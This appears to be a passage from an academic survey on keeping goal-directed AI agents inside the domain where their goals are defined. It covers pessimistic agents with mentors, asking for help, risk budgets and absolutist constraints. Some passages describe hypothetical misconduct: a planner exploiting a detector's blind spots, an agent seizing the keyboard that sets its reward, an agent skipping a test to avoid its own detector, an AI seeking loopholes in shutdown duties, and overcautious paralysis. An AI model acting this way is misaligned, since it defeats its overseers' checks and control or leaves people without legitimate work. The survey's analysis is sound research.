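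The theorem applies to a regime detector if each alarm carries a penalty in one reward function and each actual exit carries the same penalty in the other. Unless the detector's errors happen to leave the ranking of policies unchanged, some policy will set off fewer alarms than another and cause more exits. The agent may not choose that policy, and the difference may be tiny. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* acknowledges that small, rare reversals are unlikely to matter for safety.

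To separate small reversals from large ones, it considers an agent that plans with an imperfect model of how the world changes. Let the reward at each step be between 0 and 1, and let δ be the model's largest error, over all states and actions, in the probability of what happens next. A reversal is serious if the model prefers one policy by more than ε while the other policy is really better by more than ε. None can occur if the agent's planning horizon, which is roughly the number of future steps it cares about, is at most

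H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

If ε is 1, the most the agent can earn in a single step, this simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. An agent whose model is never wrong by more than one part in 10,000 can safely plan 101 steps ahead. To plan 1,001 steps ahead, it needs a model a hundred times more accurate.

But δ is the largest error anywhere, including outside D. Suppose the agent's theory is accurate to one part in 10,000 inside D, but completely wrong about the result of one action that leads out of it. Then δ is 1, and the safe horizon falls from 101 steps to two. A detector would restore the longer horizon if, and only if, it blocked every such action. Even this calculation is optimistic for an agent with an outdated ontology, because the formula assumes the model contains every possible state of the world and is wrong only about their probabilities.

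The agent could accept an imperfect detector and search less hard. If it picked an approved plan at random, it would cause an exit once in 9,400 times, but its average yield would be about zero. Suppose instead that it searches a million plans and picks at random from the 9,400 approved plans in the top 1%. About 22 of these are exits, so its chance of causing one is about 0.23%. Its average yield is about 2.7, compared with 4.9 for the best safe plan. But to calculate these figures, the designers need to know how wrong the agent's estimates are outside D, where it has no data.

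## Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, which avoids causing unprecedented events

A regime detector has to recognize states outside D, and a planner that searches hard enough will find some that the detector misses. An agent could instead avoid causing anything that has never happened before, which requires no description of the forbidden states. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent that does roughly this and proved a theorem about it. They were concerned with failures in general, not undefined goals, but their theorem comes closest to forbidding these states without an explicit boundary.

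### How the agent chooses

At each step the agent acts, then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. It has a list of world-models, possibly infinite, each of which gives the probability of the next observation and reward based on everything that has happened so far. The agent's prior gives every model a nonzero probability. After each step, the agent multiplies each model's probability by the probability that the model gave to the observation and reward it received, then rescales the results so that they sum to one.

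The designers choose a number β between 0 and 1. The agent ranks the models by their current probability and takes them from the top until their total exceeds β. It then judges each policy by its value in whichever of these models it does worst, and chooses the policy whose worst value is highest:

max over π of min over ν in M_β of V_ν(π)

Here M_β is the set of top models, and V_ν(π) is the value of policy π in model ν. This value is the expected reward from now on, with later rewards counting for less, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

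Suppose the diamond maximizer from the workshop works this way and has three models, with probabilities chosen for illustration. In model A (0.90), graphite blocks can collide safely. In model B (0.08), a collision soon wrecks the workshop, and in model C (0.02), the press wrecks it too.

| Policy | A (0.90) | B (0.08) | C (0.02) | Worst of A | Worst of A, B | Worst of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
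| Wait | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | **0.1** |
| Press | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 | **0.5** | 0 |
| Collide | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0 | **0.9** | 0.05 | 0 |

If β is 0.5, the agent considers only model A and collides the blocks. An ordinary agent that averaged over all three models would do the same, since colliding has an average value of about 0.81. If β is 0.95, the agent also considers model B and chooses to press. At 0.99, it considers all three models and waits. Earlier researchers had tried agents that assume the worst of every possible outcome, and one of them, Chris Gaskett, found in 2003 that this did more harm than good. With β, the designers can limit the pessimism to models that the agent finds reasonably plausible.

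An agent that always waits would learn very little, so Cohen and Hutter gave it a mentor, which can be a person or a program that people already trust. The agent also has a list of mentor-models, which are guesses about the mentor's policy. At each step it picks one world-model and one mentor-model at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates X, the value that this mentor would achieve in this world. It compares X with Y, the best worst-case value from the formula above, and lets the mentor act if

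X > Y + Z

where Z is a random positive number. It also lets the mentor act whenever Y is zero, because then every policy is worthless in at least one plausible model.

Suppose the agent is sure that its mentor would use the press, and Z is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. With β at 0.99, Y is 0.1. The agent picks model A 90% of the time, where X is 0.6, and defers if Z is below 0.5, which has a 25% chance. Including the smaller contribution from model B, the chance that the agent defers is about 24%. With β at 0.95 the chance is 4.5%, and with β at 0.5 the agent never defers, since it expects to do better than the mentor.

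When the mentor uses the press and nothing breaks, the agent rules out model C. Its worst-case value for pressing rises to 0.5, and it starts using the press itself, even with β at 0.99. It will not collide blocks until other evidence has raised the probability of model A above 0.99. But if model C had been right, the mentor's use of the press would have wrecked the workshop, and the agent would have learned from that.

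### The three results

Cohen and Hutter first proved that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor. With probability one, the limit inferior over time of the value of the agent's policy minus the value of the mentor's policy is at least zero. Both values start from the position the agent has reached, so if the mentor has already wrecked the workshop, the agent only has to do as well as the mentor would in the wrecked workshop.

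The agent can also do better than the mentor. In one example, the reward is 1 for choosing heads and 1/2 for choosing tails, and the mentor chooses by tossing a fair coin. For every value of β, the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run. Cohen and Hutter expected a 99% pessimistic agent to outperform people on many tasks, because they thought people very often miss patterns that are 99% likely to be real, given what those people have observed. They had no proof of this for complicated environments.

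The second result is that the probability of deferring to the mentor approaches zero. This follows from the first, because the agent defers when the mentor seems likely to do much better, and eventually the mentor no longer seems likely to.

The third result, which Cohen and Hutter call the Probably Respecting Precedent Theorem, is the one that resembles the ban. An event E is any set of histories that end in an action, and E happens when the agent's history, including its latest action, belongs to that set. The list of world-models has to contain every model that a computer can run within certain limits of time and memory, and a computer must be able to recognize E within related limits. For example, if the list contains every model that runs in polynomial time, the theorem applies to every event that a program can recognize in polynomial time. For such an event,

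P(the agent never causes E for the first time) ≥ 1 − (1 − β) / (c_E × w(μ))

where μ is the true environment, w(μ) is its prior probability and c_E is a positive constant that depends on E. As β approaches 1, so does the right-hand side. If E ever happens, it will probably be because the mentor took the action that made it happen. The designers don't have to describe E or even think of it.

The proof uses a false model, μ_E, which is identical to the true environment, μ, until E happens and then gives a reward of zero forever. Its program is the program for μ with a check for E added, so it is on the agent's list. Until E happens, μ and μ_E make the same predictions, so observations leave the ratio of their probabilities at its starting value, c_E.

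The models outside the top set have a total probability below 1 − β, so μ_E must be in the set if its probability is higher than 1 − β. Any policy that starts by causing E then has a worst-case value of zero. The agent prefers a policy with a positive worst-case value if there is one, and otherwise defers to the mentor.

This could still fail if a run of misleading observations made the true model look improbable, which would lower the probability of μ_E too. A standard inequality due to the mathematician Joseph Doob limits this risk. The chance that the true model's probability ever falls to 1/k of its starting value is at most 1/k, so a fall to one hundredth has at most a 1% chance. The theorem follows from setting k to the factor at which μ_E could drop out of the top set.

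### How much pessimism the theorem needs

Since c_E is the ratio of the two prior probabilities, c_E × w(μ) is the prior probability of μ_E. Suppose a model's prior probability halves with every extra bit in its program, as it does in many versions of AIXI, and that μ_E takes only 100 bits. Its prior probability is then about 8 × 10⁻³¹. To keep the chance of causing E below 1%, β must be within about 8 × 10⁻³³ of 1. If E takes ten more bits to describe, β must be about a thousand times closer to 1.

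Cohen and Hutter pointed out that the designers can greatly improve this by letting the mentor act alone at first. If the agent assigns the true environment a probability of 0.5 by the time it takes over, and E takes ten bits to describe, a β of about 0.999995 is enough. This only helps if the mentor doesn't cause E before then.

No single value of β protects against every event that the theorem covers, because the formula guarantees nothing when the prior probability of μ_E is below 1 − β. Some such limit is unavoidable, because every step is unprecedented in some respect. For example, any action at the thousandth step causes the event that the agent acts for the thousandth time. If β is high enough to guard against this event, every policy is worth zero and the agent defers. Nothing bad happens, so the false model drops out and the agent carries on. For any fixed β, only finitely many of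 these false models are probable enough to matter, so the interruptions eventually stop, but the agent also has no guarantee against events that take longer to describe.

The theorem also applies only to the moment when an event happens. If the agent launches two graphite blocks, atoms tear apart a second later, when no action can prevent it. By then every action has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent defers, and the collision counts as the mentor's action under the theorem. Cohen notes in an informal post about the work that "takes an action that will probably cause E later" is itself an event to which the theorem can apply. But a program may need far more time to recognize that event than to recognize E, because it has to predict the action's consequences, just as finding the viability kernel took more work than finding D.

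The proofs assume that the true environment is on the agent's list of world-models, and the first two results also require the mentor's policy to be on the list of mentor-models. The rewards the agent actually receives must stay above some positive minimum, so that it doesn't keep deferring to the mentor because zero reward seems possible. Cohen explains that breaking this last assumption would affect the performance results but not the safety results.

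Nobody could run the agent with a list long enough to make the first assumption plausible. The agent would have to calculate the probabilities of an enormous number of programs to find the top models, and then plan in every top model. Cohen suggested an approximation that needs less computation, in which an adversary searches for a simple model that fits past observations but predicts that the agent's plan will go badly. Nobody has proved that the theorem holds for this approximation. The performance results also don't limit how long the agent takes to match its mentor, so it might take longer than the age of the universe.

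Cohen was not sure how useful the agent would be with β high enough to be safe, even with unlimited computing power, because it might never do much better than a person. One reader of his post remarked that the agent would not take extreme action even in extreme circumstances. For example, if the workshop caught fire and could be saved only by flooding the room, which had never happened before, the agent would leave that decision to its mentor.

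### Unprecedented events and undefined goals

Strictly speaking, this agent never needs the ban, because its goal, like AIXI's, is to maximize a reward signal. But the people who assign the rewards may have a goal that is undefined in some states. So the theorem has to protect their D, which the agent's models need not represent.

An event can be unprecedented without being an exit. A diamond heavier than any before it is still a diamond, and someone who wants diamonds would be pleased with it. Whether an event is unprecedented depends only on the agent's own history. The agent in the physics building has never switched on a lamp when it starts work, so switching one on is unprecedented until its mentor does it, even if people have used the lamps for years.

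An exit can also have a precedent. If a physicist acting as mentor cools the cloud of atoms once, the theorem no longer protects against that event. The agent might still avoid cooling the atoms if it had received a low reward, but the physicist would have to know that something was wrong with the goal to give one. Likewise, a mentor who believes Fermi's theory would willingly switch on the neutrino beam, causing neutral currents and setting a precedent.

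The theorem works better for the mirrored dog. A human overseer would not know to stop the operation, but no vet would ever perform it. Cohen and Hutter showed that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never takes an action that its mentor would never take, if a program can recognize such actions within the same limits. They observed that a mentor who cannot recognize a dangerous sequence of actions may still be safe to copy, because the sequence is too complicated to carry out by accident. The robot surgeon would need a high β, since a program that recognizes the operation from the robot's movements is probably long.

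Pessimism also helps when an agent's experience doesn't settle what its reward depends on. Suppose the operators in an office type in the agent's reward. Its experience fits two hypotheses equally well: the reward depends on how satisfied the operators are, or it depends on which keys someone presses. An ordinary agent that gives the second hypothesis enough weight will seize the keyboard if it can. A pessimistic agent with both hypotheses in its top set gives this plan a low value, because the operators would be dissatisfied. It prefers to do good work, which earns high reward under both hypotheses. Cohen thought this behavior would require a much lower β than the theorem does, but he and Hutter presented the argument informally. The argument works only if some plan does well under both hypotheses.

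The theorem also doesn't cover an exit that no model on the list can express, as Fermi's theory could not express a W boson. If every model on the list describes a world of classical atoms, the true environment is not on the list, so none of the proofs apply. Adding every program a computer could run would remove this gap but wouldn't show where D ends. Armstrong has pointed out that AIXI would go from classical to quantum physics by making some programs more probable and others less, which is what it does after every observation. Neither AIXI's calculation nor the pessimistic agent's marks this change as special.

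### When to be cautious

Armstrong's *“How conservative” should the partial maximisers be?* discusses designs for cases where nobody can define the goal they really want, so the AI has to pursue a substitute. These designs, which include the pessimistic agent, limit how hard the AI pursues the substitute, in the hope that a moderate gain on it will still be a gain on the real goal. Armstrong's main objection is that it isn't clear how conservative such agents really are, and that a parameter like β contains no useful information about how conservative they should be.

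With the three workshop models, the agent switches from colliding to pressing when β reaches 0.90, and from pressing to waiting at 0.98. These thresholds depend on the models' probabilities, not on where atoms stop being atoms. They also depend on how the agent divides up its hypotheses. If model B is split into ten models with a probability of 0.008 each, which differ only in the color of the sparks, model C becomes the second most probable. With β at 0.91, the agent then considers A and C and decides to wait. Before the split, it would have pressed at the same β, although its beliefs about the danger have not changed.

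Designers could start with β close to 1 and lower it until the agent becomes useful. But safe behavior at one value is weak evidence that the next will be safe, because the agent's choice can switch from pressing to colliding when a single model drops out of the top set.

Armstrong's alternative is to make the agent more cautious as its reward splinters. This would tie caution to the actual problem, whereas β applies the same standard in ordinary situations and at the edge of D. But Armstrong's approach can miss whatever the agent's model leaves out, while the theorem protects against events that nobody has thought to represent. An agent could combine the two, with a moderately high β at all times and extra caution whenever the readings of the reward disagree.

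### Learning from a mentor without a prior

Cohen and Hutter's agent decides when to ask for help by calculating probabilities over a vast list of models. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) looked for a guarantee that doesn't require this calculation. In their setting, the agent receives an input at each step and either chooses an action or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm, and the agent tries to maximize the product of these probabilities over all T steps. The agent never observes these probabilities, since in reality people see only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was.

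Most learning theory allows mistakes as long as they become rare. For example, an agent that makes 100 mistakes in its first 10,000 steps and 1,000 in its first million has an error rate that falls towards zero. But if each mistake has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the agent has only a 0.6% chance of avoiding catastrophe in the first 10,000 steps. Plaut and colleagues therefore required the total difference between the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe and the mentor's to approach zero.

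They first proved that this is impossible in general. In the worst case, any agent that asks for help less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could avoid it with certainty. If the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn, an agent can make both its extra risk and the rate at which it asks for help approach zero.

Whether a rule is simple enough to learn depends on how the inputs arise. Suppose the mentor uses the press only below some temperature unknown to the agent. If an opponent chooses the inputs, it can always pick a temperature between the highest one where the mentor pressed and the lowest one where the mentor refused, so the agent can make unlimited mistakes even with this simple rule. If the opponent can choose only a reasonably spread-out distribution of temperatures, few inputs fall into this gap as it shrinks,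 and the agent can learn the rule.

The agent also needs a way to reuse old advice. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalization. If x is the current input and x′ an earlier one, then following the mentor's advice for x′ lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most

L × (distance between x and x′)

where L is a constant that the agent doesn't have to know. If L is 2 and the inputs are 0.01 apart, the old advice adds at most two percentage points of risk. The distance can depend on any features of the situation, not just physical position.

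An agent under the ban relies mostly on this assumption. If the features leave out the handedness of molecules, a mirrored dog can have a distance of zero from an ordinary one. The inequality then implies that the usual food is equally safe for both, which is false for any L. Local generalization replaces Cohen and Hutter's list of models with a measure of similarity, and that measure can leave out the difference between an exit and an ordinary state. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) builds on the same setting and reduces the problem to active learning, in which a learner chooses which examples to ask about. It also explains that the objective can be interpreted as limiting total irreversible damage instead of the chance of a single catastrophe. This interpretation would suit the workshop, where some exits destroy more than others.

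Plaut has since made asking for help the center of a research agenda. He argues that there are some questions that no amount of training can settle in advance. A robot might learn to make coffee on counters that hold only mugs and ingredients, and later find a vase in its way. Breaking the vase could be good, bad or neutral, and the robot's training is consistent with all three. Constant supervision could prevent a mistake, but there may be too few people to supervise every robot, and they may react too slowly. Plaut wants the agent to recognize its own uncertainty, ask for help, and do something safe while it waits for an answer.

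An agent with bad aims might not ask the mentor. Plaut accepts this and intends his method as part of training, where the designers would make the agent uncertain about its real objective so that asking is useful to it. This depends on the training succeeding. The mentor also has to know the answer, and the owner of the mirrored dog would not.

Some of the newer work deals with agents that can't ask for help. Plaut's agenda includes a 2025 project by Bonagiri and colleagues on language-model agents that quit in risky situations, and a 2026 paper by Liaw and Plaut with theoretical guarantees for learning without help. Quitting is sensible for an agent about to delete a file, but a robot surgeon halfway through an operation may do more harm by stopping.

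## The skier cases: absolute bans under risk and the threat of paralysis

Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent can leave a risky decision to its mentor. An agent without a mentor must decide how large a chance of exit it may take. Moral philosophers have argued about the same problem, because some moral theories, called absolutist, also contain prohibitions that hold whatever the consequences. Immanuel Kant, for example, held that people must always keep their promises, however much good breaking one would do.

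### Two skiers

Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, imagined a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people unless someone shoots him. Nobody can be certain whether he is doing it on purpose or has no idea that anyone is below him. If he is doing it on purpose, he is not innocent, and an absolutist can allow the shot. If he has no idea, the absolutist prohibition on intentionally killing innocent people forbids it, even to save ten lives.

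If the absolutist forbids the shot whenever there is any chance that the skier is innocent, she can never shoot, because there is always some chance. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, showed that almost anything a person does might break a promise they have forgotten making, so someone who must never risk breaking a promise can hardly do anything. But if the prohibition applied only when the skier was certainly innocent, it would have almost no effect, because people are almost never certain of anything.

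The remaining option is a threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the absolutist allows the shot when the chance of innocence is below 5%. Two skiers on two slopes are each about to bury ten people, and each is 4% likely to be innocent. She may shoot either skier, whether or not she shoots the other. But if she shoots both, the chance that she kills at least one innocent person is 1 − 0.96², or about 7.8%, which is above her threshold, so she may not shoot both even though each shot is permitted.

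Huemer thought this violates a plausible principle he named "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". Under this principle, if it is right to do A whether or not one does B, and right to do B whether or not one does A, then it is right to do both. The words "whether or not" exclude cases where the acts affect each other. For instance, a bomb may be safe if someone cuts either the red wire or the blue one, but explode if they cut both. The two skiers are on separate slopes, so shooting one has no effect on the other.

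His argument applies beyond moral rules to any view with lexical priority, where one consideration outweighs any amount of another. A hard prohibition on exits is such a view, because under it no amount of diamond can justify an exit.

Many absolutists would allow killing a person who unknowingly threatens others, so the skier is a disputed example. Huemer preferred the example of criminal trials. Courts that required certainty of guilt would convict nobody, but if they accept anything less, they will eventually punish an innocent person.

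### Which risks to add together

An absolutist can reply that the threshold applies to all of an agent's acts taken together, not to each act separately. The agent may then shoot either skier, but not both. Huemer objected that this fails for long series of acts. Suppose the threshold is 5%, and courts convict only when the chance of innocence is below a thousandth of that, or one in 20,000. Over millions of trials, the courts will almost certainly punish someone innocent, so the rule forbids even this cautious policy.

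It is also unclear whose acts to count. If jurors count only their own past verdicts, a juror who once convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence may need 99% certainty of guilt today, while a newcomer on the same jury needs only 95%. If they count everyone's verdicts, each conviction anywhere raises the standard for all later juries. An agent under the ban has the same problem. If it counts exits risked by other people, their actions can use up its allowance. If it counts only its own, ten copies of the agent, each limited to a 1% chance of causing an exit, can together have an almost 10% chance of causing one.

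Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, defended the threshold differently. On their view, moral constraints protect individual people, and a pair of skiers has no rights of its own. Neither skier faces more than a 4% chance of wrongful death, so the absolutist may shoot both.

Huemer criticized the most natural version of this view with the case of a soldier who can end a war in several ways, all of which save far more lives than they take. He can shoot a man who has a 10.1% chance of being a non-combatant. He can also have a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it with a bomb, killing a million innocent people. If the limit on risk is 10% for each person, the rule forbids the shot but allows the bomb, because each city has only a 10% chance of being chosen.

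Even if this defense works for people, it doesn't help the diamond maximizer. Huemer noted that the problem of pairs returns when two acts threaten the same person, and the maximizer's acts all endanger the same workshop.

Critics also complain that any threshold is arbitrary. Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, tried to derive one from a principle called stochastic dominance. One option dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach at least one level. His example is a man with a ticket to a big game who may have promised to help a friend paint her house. Apart from any promise, the game is worth 20 to him and painting is worth 5. Keeping a promise counts as infinitely good, and breaking one as infinitely bad. If the chance that he promised is p, painting has probability p of being worth at least 20, and the game has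 probability 1 − p. Painting therefore dominates when p is at least one half.

In the workshop, this reasoning would not rule out a press with a 49% chance of exit. Even the 50% threshold requires counting restraint as infinitely good when the act would have caused an exit. If waiting scores only its one unit of diamond, pressing always has some chance of doing better, so waiting dominates only when an exit is certain. Tarsney's threshold is less arbitrary than others, but it is much too high for an agent that is supposed to stay inside D. *Moral priorities under risk* (2020) also argues that theories with lexical priorities can give satisfactory guidance in risky situations.

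Huemer's own solution was to give up infinite weights, which for exits means going back to a finite penalty. An act with a one-in-a-million chance of exit then carries the same expected penalty however many such acts the agent has already performed. This removes the paradox of pairs, but it also removes the absolute ban on exits.

### A million acts at one in a million

An agent that acts all day faces the skier problem many times over. Suppose a rule permits any act whose chance of exit is at most one in a million, and the agent performs a million acts that just meet this standard. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one exit is

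1 − 0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

At one act per second, this takes less than twelve days. After ten million acts, the chance is about 99.995%, even though every act complied with the rule.

The risks may not be independent. If the one-in-a-million chance is a doubt about whether the press can tear atoms apart at all, the first pressing shows whether it can, and a million pressings are no more dangerous than one. But however the risks are related, the total chance of exit is never more than their sum. The designers can therefore give the agent a lifetime risk budget. The agent starts with an allowance, say 1%, subtracts each act's chance of exit, and refuses any act whose chance of exit exceeds what remains. If its estimates are right, the chance that it ever causes an exit is at most 1%.

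If each act carries a one-in-a-million risk, this allowance covers 10,000 acts, which an agent acting once a second would use up in less than three hours. The agent therefore gains by finding safer acts. In the workshop, 1% covers ten days of pressing, which yield 100 units of diamond if nothing goes wrong, or ten billion days of waiting, which yield ten billion units. The risk of colliding graphite is ten times the whole allowance.

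With unlimited time, the agent should wait. If the workshop closes after 30 days, the agent's best plan is to press on nine of them and wait on the other 21, which yields 111 units. Pressing on a tenth day would use up the whole allowance and leave none for waiting.

The allowance can last for ever only if the agent's acts keep getting safer without end. Suppose the agent may use half of it on the first act, a quarter on the second, an eighth on the third and so on. By the 34th act, the limit would be below one in a trillion, the risk of waiting a day. A slower schedule would only postpone this, because limits with a finite total must eventually fall below any fixed risk.

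### An absolutist AI

In *Absolutist AI*, Barrington (2023) argued that designers should nevertheless build absolute constraints into AI systems, and proposed a decision rule that handles risk. The agent scores each act by how seriously it would violate the agent's duties, so that two killings count twice as much as one. It multiplies this score by the probability of the violation and rounds the result to the nearest multiple of some number n. It then chooses the act with the best rounded score, breaking ties by highest expected value.

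In the workshop, let an exit score −1 and let n be 0.01. The expected scores are −10⁻¹² for waiting, −0.001 for pressing and −0.1 for colliding. The scores for waiting and pressing both round to zero, so the agent presses. So far, this is the same as limiting the chance of exit to half a percent.

The difference appears when some exits are worse than others. If a failed press would destroy ten workshops, pressing scores −0.01, which no longer rounds to zero, so the agent waits. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, discussed ignoring small probabilities, a simpler rule that also lets absolutist theories handle risk. *Absolutist AI* rejects that rule because it treats a small risk of killing one person the same as an equal risk of killing a billion people.

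Rounding also helps when every option is too risky. Suppose two acts score −0.301 and −0.302. Both round to −0.30, so the agent picks the one that makes more diamond. A rule that always took the smaller risk would give up any amount of diamond for a difference of one in a thousand. The rounding rule can do this too, but only when the two scores fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary.

The scores are harder to justify for exits from D. An agent can count the atoms that a failed press would destroy, because there were atoms inside D to count. But someone has to judge states outside D to say whether cooling a cloud of atoms until its temperature has two meanings is a more or less serious violation of the ban than mirror-imaging a dog.

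The rule alone also doesn't stop risk from accumulating. If each act carries a one-in-a-million risk, each risk rounds to zero. Barrington recognized that an agent could replace one certain killing with many acts that each have a small chance of killing, and suggested rounding more finely as the agent takes more risks, which in effect sets a limit on total risk that gets stricter as the agent approaches it.

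Barrington showed that the rule violates the Sure Thing Principle, which says that if you ought to do something when E is true, and also when E is false, then you ought to do it. In his example, Ronnie is pointing a revolver with 100 chambers, one of them loaded, at a woman named Amber. If chamber 1 is loaded, pulling the trigger will kill her, but not pulling it will let many other people die. Otherwise, pulling it will only frighten her. Ronnie must not kill, but has no duty to save lives, and a 1% risk of killing is small enough to round to zero. If he knew chamber 1 was loaded, he would have to refrain, and if he knew it wasn't, he would have no reason to scare Amber. But since he doesn't know, he ought to pull the trigger.

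Barrington considered this reasonable for an absolutist, because the duty applies only when the risk is high enough. But a fixed limit on risk can also give an agent a reason to avoid information. Suppose the limit is 1%, and pressing a batch of graphite has a 0.5% chance of causing an exit. A free test would show whether the batch is good (0.05% risk) or bad (4.55% risk), and nine batches in ten are good. Without the test, the agent is allowed to press, for an expected yield of about 9.95 units. With the test, it must wait whenever a batch is bad, which lowers its expected yield to about 9.1 units. It will therefore skip the test, even though testing would cut its chance of causing an exit by more than 90%. Unless the designers required the test, the agent would have a reason to switch off its own regime detector.

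One of the four safety benefits Barrington claimed for absolute constraints is protection against hidden mistakes in an AI's goals. If an AI concludes that it should kill millions of people, that conclusion is far more likely to come from wrong goals than to reflect what its designers want, so a ban on such killing should improve its behavior. This argument is weaker for a ban on exits, because people sometimes want them. For example, an AI that wanted to perform the first heart transplant might have had good goals.

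The second benefit of a prohibition is that it can rule out outcomes that may really be more valuable by some standard, such as replacing humanity with a much larger and happier population, without changing the AI's beliefs. Designers could instead try to prevent such outcomes by giving the AI a false belief that humans are worth more, but that belief would affect its other conclusions and might not survive new evidence.

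Constraints would also make exploration safer. Many AI systems learn by trying things, and some acts are too dangerous to try even once. Finally, constraints could let an AI accept its creators' control without wanting it. It might prefer that nobody press its shutdown button but have a duty not to interfere with the button and to comply if someone presses it. Barrington admitted that such an AI would look for loopholes, so the designers would have to specify its duties precisely.

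*Absolutist AI* supports these claims with arguments, not experiments. It suggests training an AI to respect risk by punishing it for dangerous acts even when they succeed, such as prescribing a headache pill that cured the patient but had a 50% chance of killing him. Another possibility is to train one part to propose plans and another to veto those with unacceptable risks. Both methods require good risk estimates, and the planner in the second could, like any planner, find dangerous plans that the vetoing part misses.

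### When stopping is not safe

A budget, a veto and a very low risk limit can all lead the agent to do nothing, which helps only if doing nothing is safe. Suppose that a high-pressure vessel in the workshop has a one-in-a-million chance of causing an exit on any day when the agent maintains it, and a 1% chance on any day when nobody does. A lifetime risk budget of 0.1% is used up after a thousand days of maintenance. If the agent then stops, the chance of an exit in the following year is about 97%, compared with less than 0.04% if it exceeds the budget and keeps working.

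The budget fails here because it counts risks against the agent even when the agent is reducing them. If it counted only the extra risk compared with stopping, maintenance would use none of the budget. But this requires the agent to predict what would happen without it, and it doesn't help when every option, including stopping, will probably cause an exit.

In *Requirements for Aligned, Dynamic Resolution of Conflicts in Operational Constraints*, Jones, Wray and Laird (2026) studied situations where an agent can't satisfy all of its rules. Some rules contradict each other in every situation. Others are consistent, but the agent lacks the time, space or information to follow them all. Designers can often remove contradictions in advance, so Jones and colleagues focused on conflicts that arise from the situation.

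In one simulation, an autonomous ship has urgent orders to return to port. When it is 20 nautical miles away, it learns that a sailor fell overboard earlier, 25 to 35 miles from port. It has enough fuel to go back about ten miles safely. A policy that weighs the value of a rescue against that of reaching port can perform well overall, but it sometimes makes the ship turn away after spotting the sailor. Most people would find this unacceptable. A policy that turns back for port only while the sailor is still missing achieved nearly the same results without abandoning anyone in sight.

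In another simulation, pirates attack four merchant ships at once, and the navy ship can reach only one in time. Ranking its duties doesn't help, because it has the same duty to all four. Jones and colleagues compared three strategies over 1,000 runs: defend the nearest ship, defend the ship with the highest likely ransom, or combine the ransom with the chance of arriving in time. The third strategy avoided the most ransom on average. When two of the merchant ships had water cannons and could defend themselves, the navy ship did worse if it ignored this, because it sometimes protected ships that didn't need help.

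Suppose that four presses in the diamond workshop overheat together, and the agent can cool only one. Zero tolerance forbids every option, including doing nothing, and doesn't distinguish between losing three presses and losing four, so the agent needs another rule. It could minimize the number of exits, or the amount of diamond that disappears from D, which it can measure in its old terms. It could also look for an option it had overlooked. In another scenario from Jones and colleagues, the navy ship seems to have to choose between stopping pirates and inspecting an unidentified drifting object. It avoids the choice by sending an aerial drone to mark the object with a beacon, so that it can probably find the object again later.

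Jones and colleagues chose cases where they thought the reasonable response was obvious, and did not test what people would want. But their analysis suggests that an agent needs to know a lot to break its rules sensibly. It needs to know what people value about each rule, which sources of information to trust, and whether a new option will resolve the conflict. An agent whose goal has become undefined may lack this knowledge just when it has to choose.

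### The paralysis argument

The philosophers Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill derived the danger of paralysis from the effects of ordinary actions, rather than from small probabilities as in the cases so far. As D'Alessandro summarizes it in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, their argument starts from two assumptions that many philosophers who believe in moral duties accept: causing a harm is much worse than failing to provide a similar benefit, and causing a harm is worse than allowing a similar one.

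Suppose someone drives to the supermarket and slightly delays the traffic. Some of the people they delay will conceive a child at a slightly different moment, so a different child will be born. This child and their descendants will suffer and cause others to suffer, and the driver is a partial cause of all this. The trip also causes many benefits, but they probably don't outweigh the harms as vastly as the first assumption requires. If the driver had stayed at home, other people would have been born and suffered, but the driver would only have allowed this. Therefore people should do as little as possible.

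Mogensen and MacAskill wanted defenders of these assumptions to revise them or accept a strong duty to improve the distant future. They did not conclude that people should stay at home. D'Alessandro favors a reply by the philosopher Charlotte Unruh, who rejects the assumption that causing harm is always worse than allowing it. She argues that the two are equally bad, other things being equal, when an act doesn't increase anyone's risk of harm beforehand. The driver changes who will suffer but doesn't make any particular person more likely to suffer, so the special reason against causing harm doesn't apply.

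An agent that must not cause exits but may allow them faces a similar threat of paralysis. When the agent in the physics building warms a corridor, a physicist may stop to take off her coat and reach the laboratory a minute later, which changes the time of the next exit. Over the years, the agent's small choices will affect the timing of every exit upstairs. If the agent counts itself as a cause of all these exits, it has to switch itself off.

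Unruh's reply suggests fixing this by counting only acts that make exits more likely. Warming the corridor changes when the physicists cool their atoms, but not how likely they are to do it. However, this doesn't solve the problem of accumulated risk, because each use of the press does make an exit more likely.

### Rules that could make an agent more dangerous

A ban that paralyses an agent may not provide safety, even if we are willing to accept the paralysis. D'Alessandro points out that people are likely to replace an AI that refuses many of their requests. If the replacement has no ban, the original agent's ban no longer protects anyone.

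D'Alessandro's larger claim is that an AI with respectable moral rules may be more dangerous than it looks. The argument starts from the same assumption, that causing harm is much worse than failing to provide a benefit. Everyone who is born will suffer, so the assumption implies that nobody should have children unless the children's lives would contain vastly more good than bad. The philosopher David Benatar, who reached this conclusion by a related argument, accepts that it would be better if humanity died out.

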